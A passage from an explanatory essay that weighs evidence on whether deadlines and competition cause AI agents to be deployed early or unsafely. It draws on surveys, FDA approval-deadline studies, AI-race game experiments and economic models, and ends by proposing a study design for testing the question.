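| Simple tools | 20 launches, 1 early | 80 launches, 4 early |
| Total | 100 launches, 33 early | 100 launches, 12 early |

Early deployment was nearly three times as common under tight deadlines because the banks were in more of a hurry to launch agents. The deadlines themselves had no effect on any launch, so relaxing all of them would have prevented none of the 45 early deployments.

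### Who is accountable when an agent fails

Monte Carlo's survey comes closest to testing whether pressure and early deployment occur together. Sekuj compares organizations by who is accountable when an agent fails. Where engineering alone was accountable, 70% of builders expected to significantly rebuild systems they had already released, and 63% had discovered an agent with access they didn't know about. Where engineering and leadership shared accountability, the figures were 22% and 39%. (At least one online summary wrongly gave the 70% and 22% as rates of unauthorized access.) Knowles adds that pressure to deploy quickly was lower where accountability was shared.

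Accountability, pressure and trouble after launch seem to be related, but neither kind of trouble is the same as early deployment. For example, a team might plan to rebuild a safe agent because a better model has come out.

The gap also has several other possible explanations, including the number of agents each company runs. If each agent has a 10% chance of having access that nobody expected, the chance of finding at least one such agent is 41% at a company with five agents (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% at a company with ten. Those percentages are close to the survey's 39% and 63%, even though both companies take equal care with each agent. Company size could matter for the same reason, because large companies may both run more agents and leave them to a specialized engineering department.

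Experience could also explain the gap, since a company that has run agents for two years may have finished its rebuilding and involved its leaders along the way. Better detection could explain part of it too, because engineers who will take all the blame for a failure have a strong reason to search for unexpected access, and so find more of it. Or the failures could come first, with leaders distancing themselves from an agent after it goes wrong.

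If the groups were small, chance could explain the gap in unexpected access, but it is less likely to explain the gap in rebuilding. Knowles counts 165 builders in the survey. If both groups were random samples of only 20 builders each, the margin of error for the difference in rebuilding would be 27 points, well below the 48-point gap.

A more direct comparison would be between organizations that deployed too fast and those that didn't. Sekuj reports that 70% of builders in organizations that deployed too fast expected a major rebuild, but gives no figure for the other builders. In a product announcement, Monte Carlo puts the share of all enterprises expecting a major rebuild at 53%. If this figure comes from the same survey, and if the 70% applies to leaders as well as builders, we can estimate the missing one:

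(53% − 64% × 70%) / 36% ≈ 23%.

The gap between 70% and 23% would be large if both assumptions held, but both are doubtful. Someone who thinks a launch was rushed is probably also more inclined to predict expensive repairs, whatever condition the agent is in.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline is more useful for identifying a cause if it depends on the calendar rather than the product. In the US, for example, a law has since the 1990s set the Food and Drug Administration goals for how quickly it should finish reviewing each new drug. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a study of what happened around these deadlines.

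They first checked whether the deadlines changed the agency's behavior, and found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other points in the review cycle. They looked for signs of safety problems that emerged after the drugs went on sale, such as a withdrawal or a serious new warning on the label.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged them and published corrected figures, but maintained that the conclusions still held and that the agency's records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the agency approved 88 drugs near its deadlines between 1993 and 2005, and that these had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, compared with 5% for the others.

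Fifteen percent of 88 is about 13 drugs. At the lower rate we would expect about four, so the result depends on roughly nine drugs. The dispute over the data mattered because moving a few drugs from one group to the other could noticeably change the result.

Even with perfect data, the deadline may not have caused the problems. Drugs that raise difficult safety questions take longer to review, so they may be more likely to reach the deadline, while reviewers approve the simple ones early. If this were the whole explanation, drugs that the agency approved just after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those it approved just before.

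Another check uses dates unrelated to how long a review has taken. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. The difficulty of the drugs is a less likely explanation for this result, because difficult drugs have no particular reason to be ready for approval at these times. However, regulators may not have chosen at random which applications to finish before these dates.

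These studies make it plausible that a deadline can cause people to release products with more safety problems. The effect could be stronger at an AI company because, unlike a drug regulator, the company profits from the launch. But it could also be weaker, since a company can usually move a date it set for itself.

But the drug studies are about bad judgments rather than early deployment. Regulators had judged the drugs safe enough to sell, and some of those judgments were wrong. If deadlines work the same way at the invented bank, the head of risk would examine the agent hastily, miss a fault and approve the launch. The bank's records would show that the head of risk judged the agent ready before launch, and a survey of overridden objections would find none.

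### Racing games and launch decisions

Researchers can create pressure in an experiment and decide at random who experiences it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a game in pairs online. Each player was a company developing a technology and chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or the two split the prize if they were level.

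At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In a game of average length, nine rounds, each player would earn 59 units if both always chose Safe. A player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe would win 121.6 units before any setback. Those winnings are worth 109 units on average if the chance of losing them all is 10%, but only 12 if it is 90%. Unsafe play should therefore have been much less attractive in the riskiest version, at least against a rival who stayed Safe.

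However, people chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. These were the two tests that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, and neither supported their hypotheses.

The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 65% of the time.

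The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. If position had no effect, a result this strong would arise by chance about 5% of the time in one version of the statistical model and 11% in another. The same estimates imply that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, so the paper's title is too general.

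Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations aren't causal. Every player in the game also had one rival and the same prize, so the results can't show whether people would choose Unsafe less often without a race. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the subject, but the two researchers reported plainly that their planned tests had failed.

A much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), did vary competition at random. Forty-five research teams each designed an experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, and the organizers randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of the experiments and to its competitive or noncompetitive version. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If competition had an effect of that size on managers' decisions to override a safety objection,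 and 30% would override it without competition, about 33% would override it with competition.

The results also varied widely between designs. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. A single game, including the AI race, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. Most participants were students or people without full-time jobs, and none were under pressure from a board to launch a product.

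*Using Perspective-Taking to De-escalate Launch Date Commitment* (Lee, Lee and Keil, 2018) examines a decision much closer to a real release. In two laboratory experiments, participants decided whether to keep a product's original launch date despite severe software defects. The researchers tested whether considering someone else's point of view would weaken commitment to the date. They apparently didn't vary the deadline itself, so the experiments can't show how much difference the deadline makes.

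A researcher could easily adapt this design. Several hundred product managers would read about the bank's agent, which has leaked data in 40 of 10,000 test conversations. Half would also read that a rival bank will launch a similar agent next week, and the other half that no rival has one. If 35% of the first group and 20% of the second chose to launch, the rival would have caused the difference, because chance decided who read which version. But people risk nothing by launching an imaginary agent, so the same managers might be more careful at work, or less careful if their bonus depended on the launch date.

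### When pressure delays a launch or improves it

Competition can also make a company wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or test it first and decide later. The firm that deploys first gains a larger share of the market. But if its system turns out to be unsafe, the other firm learns something about its own system without taking any risk.

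Suppose the invented bank and its rival have bought the same agent from the same supplier. If being first is worth a lot, both banks may launch before finishing their tests, although together they would earn more by waiting. If their tests are unreliable, each may prefer to let the other launch first and watch what happens. In the model, as the probability that the system is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing, to waiting for each other, to both staying out of the market, which is also what they would do if they cooperated.

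Removing the competition would therefore prevent early deployments only in some markets. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. It is based on calculations, not observations of real firms, so it can show that competition could make early deployment more or less likely, but not how often it does either.

A deadline can also encourage objections. People are often reluctant to report bad news about a software project, which researchers call the mum effect. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, suggest that managers may be able to make people more willing to report by emphasizing how little time is left to fix defects before delivery. An engineer may keep quiet about a leak if she thinks she can mention it next month, but speak up if the agent launches on Friday. Employees of the client may also be more willing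 to report a fault when an outside supplier is responsible for it, unless the supplier can hide it completely.

How much safety a company must give up to go faster can vary, although arguments about pressure often assume that it must always give up some. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a theoretical paper about competition between countries, lets the sharpness of the tradeoff between safety and performance vary. In software, automated testing can reduce the tradeoff. If the bank needs two weeks to run its 10,000 test conversations by hand but one night to run them automatically, automation lets it launch sooner and also check every later version of the agent. The bank might even buy the automation because of a tight deadline.

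Failures also delay projects. Suppose that skipping a two-week test raises the chance of an eight-week rebuild from 20% to 50%. The bank saves two weeks at launch but loses an average of 2.4 extra weeks afterward (the added 30% chance times eight weeks), so skipping the test makes the project slower on average. The repairs can also take engineers away from the next project, which then falls behind and is rushed too. But a manager still gains by skipping the test if their bonus depends on the launch date and they will have changed jobs before the rebuild.

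Missing controls may also slow deployment. In an announcement of its new monitoring software, Monte Carlo reports that about 73% of enterprises require monitoring and alerts before an agent goes live, and 63% name a lack of monitoring as a top barrier to wider deployment. These figures help the company sell its product, but the argument is reasonable, and better controls could lead these enterprises to deploy more agents sooner.

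If the tradeoff isn't fixed, longer deadlines won't necessarily make releases safer. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* uses a mathematical model in which developers care about quality but may take shortcuts because they fear that missing a deadline will damage their careers. Managers often respond by adding time to their best estimates, but in the model this doesn't always preserve quality. Real teams might also waste the added time for other reasons, such as using two extra weeks to add a feature that also needs testing.

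*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that workers' performance first rises with time pressure and then falls. If the same is true of safety work, relaxing an impossible deadline could improve it a great deal, while relaxing a comfortable one could have no effect or make it slightly worse.

### A study of dated objections

Companies already keep much of the information needed to study deadlines. Engineers record faults and objections in tracking software, which dates each entry, and release systems record when each version went live. A researcher could match these records and count the launches that went ahead with a safety objection still open or no safety assessment on file. People with the authority to accept a risk would also have to record when they did so, so that the researcher could distinguish accepted risks from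 early deployments.

The study would then need a change in deadlines that affects some teams before others. Suppose a company replaces fixed launch dates with a rule that each system launches once it meets its safety criteria, and applies the rule to half its teams this year and the rest next year.

| | Early deployments before the change | Early deployments after |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with the new rule | 20% | 12% |
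| Teams that still have fixed dates | 18% | 16% |

Early deployments fell by 8 points among the teams with the new rule. They also fell by 2 points among the other teams, perhaps because the company bought better testing tools for everyone. The estimated effect of the new rule is the difference, a drop of 6 points.

The company should draw lots to decide which teams change first. If it gives extra time only to teams in trouble, their next releases may improve simply because a very bad year is rarely followed by another. The researcher should also compare several months of records from before the change to check that the two halves of the company were already following similar trends.

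One company would probably have too few releases. With 200 releases in each of the table's four cells, the margin of error would be about 10 points, too wide to tell a 6-point effect from chance. Narrowing the margin to 6 points would take about 2,300 releases, which 30 companies could supply in two years if each made 40 a year. Because releases by the same team tend to be alike, the number needed would be higher.

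The new rule could also change what people record. Testers with more time may find more faults, making their teams look worse even though they had become more careful. If Park and colleagues are right about urgency, engineers without a deadline might instead report less, making their teams look better when nothing had improved. The researcher could address both problems by having outside specialists run the same safety tests on a random sample of the released systems, without telling them which teams had fixed dates.

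Finally, the researcher would have to count postponed and canceled launches. If the teams with the new rule release half as many systems, they will probably have fewer early deployments even if 20% of their releases are still early. A company might still consider that a success, but it would want to know what its customers had gone without.
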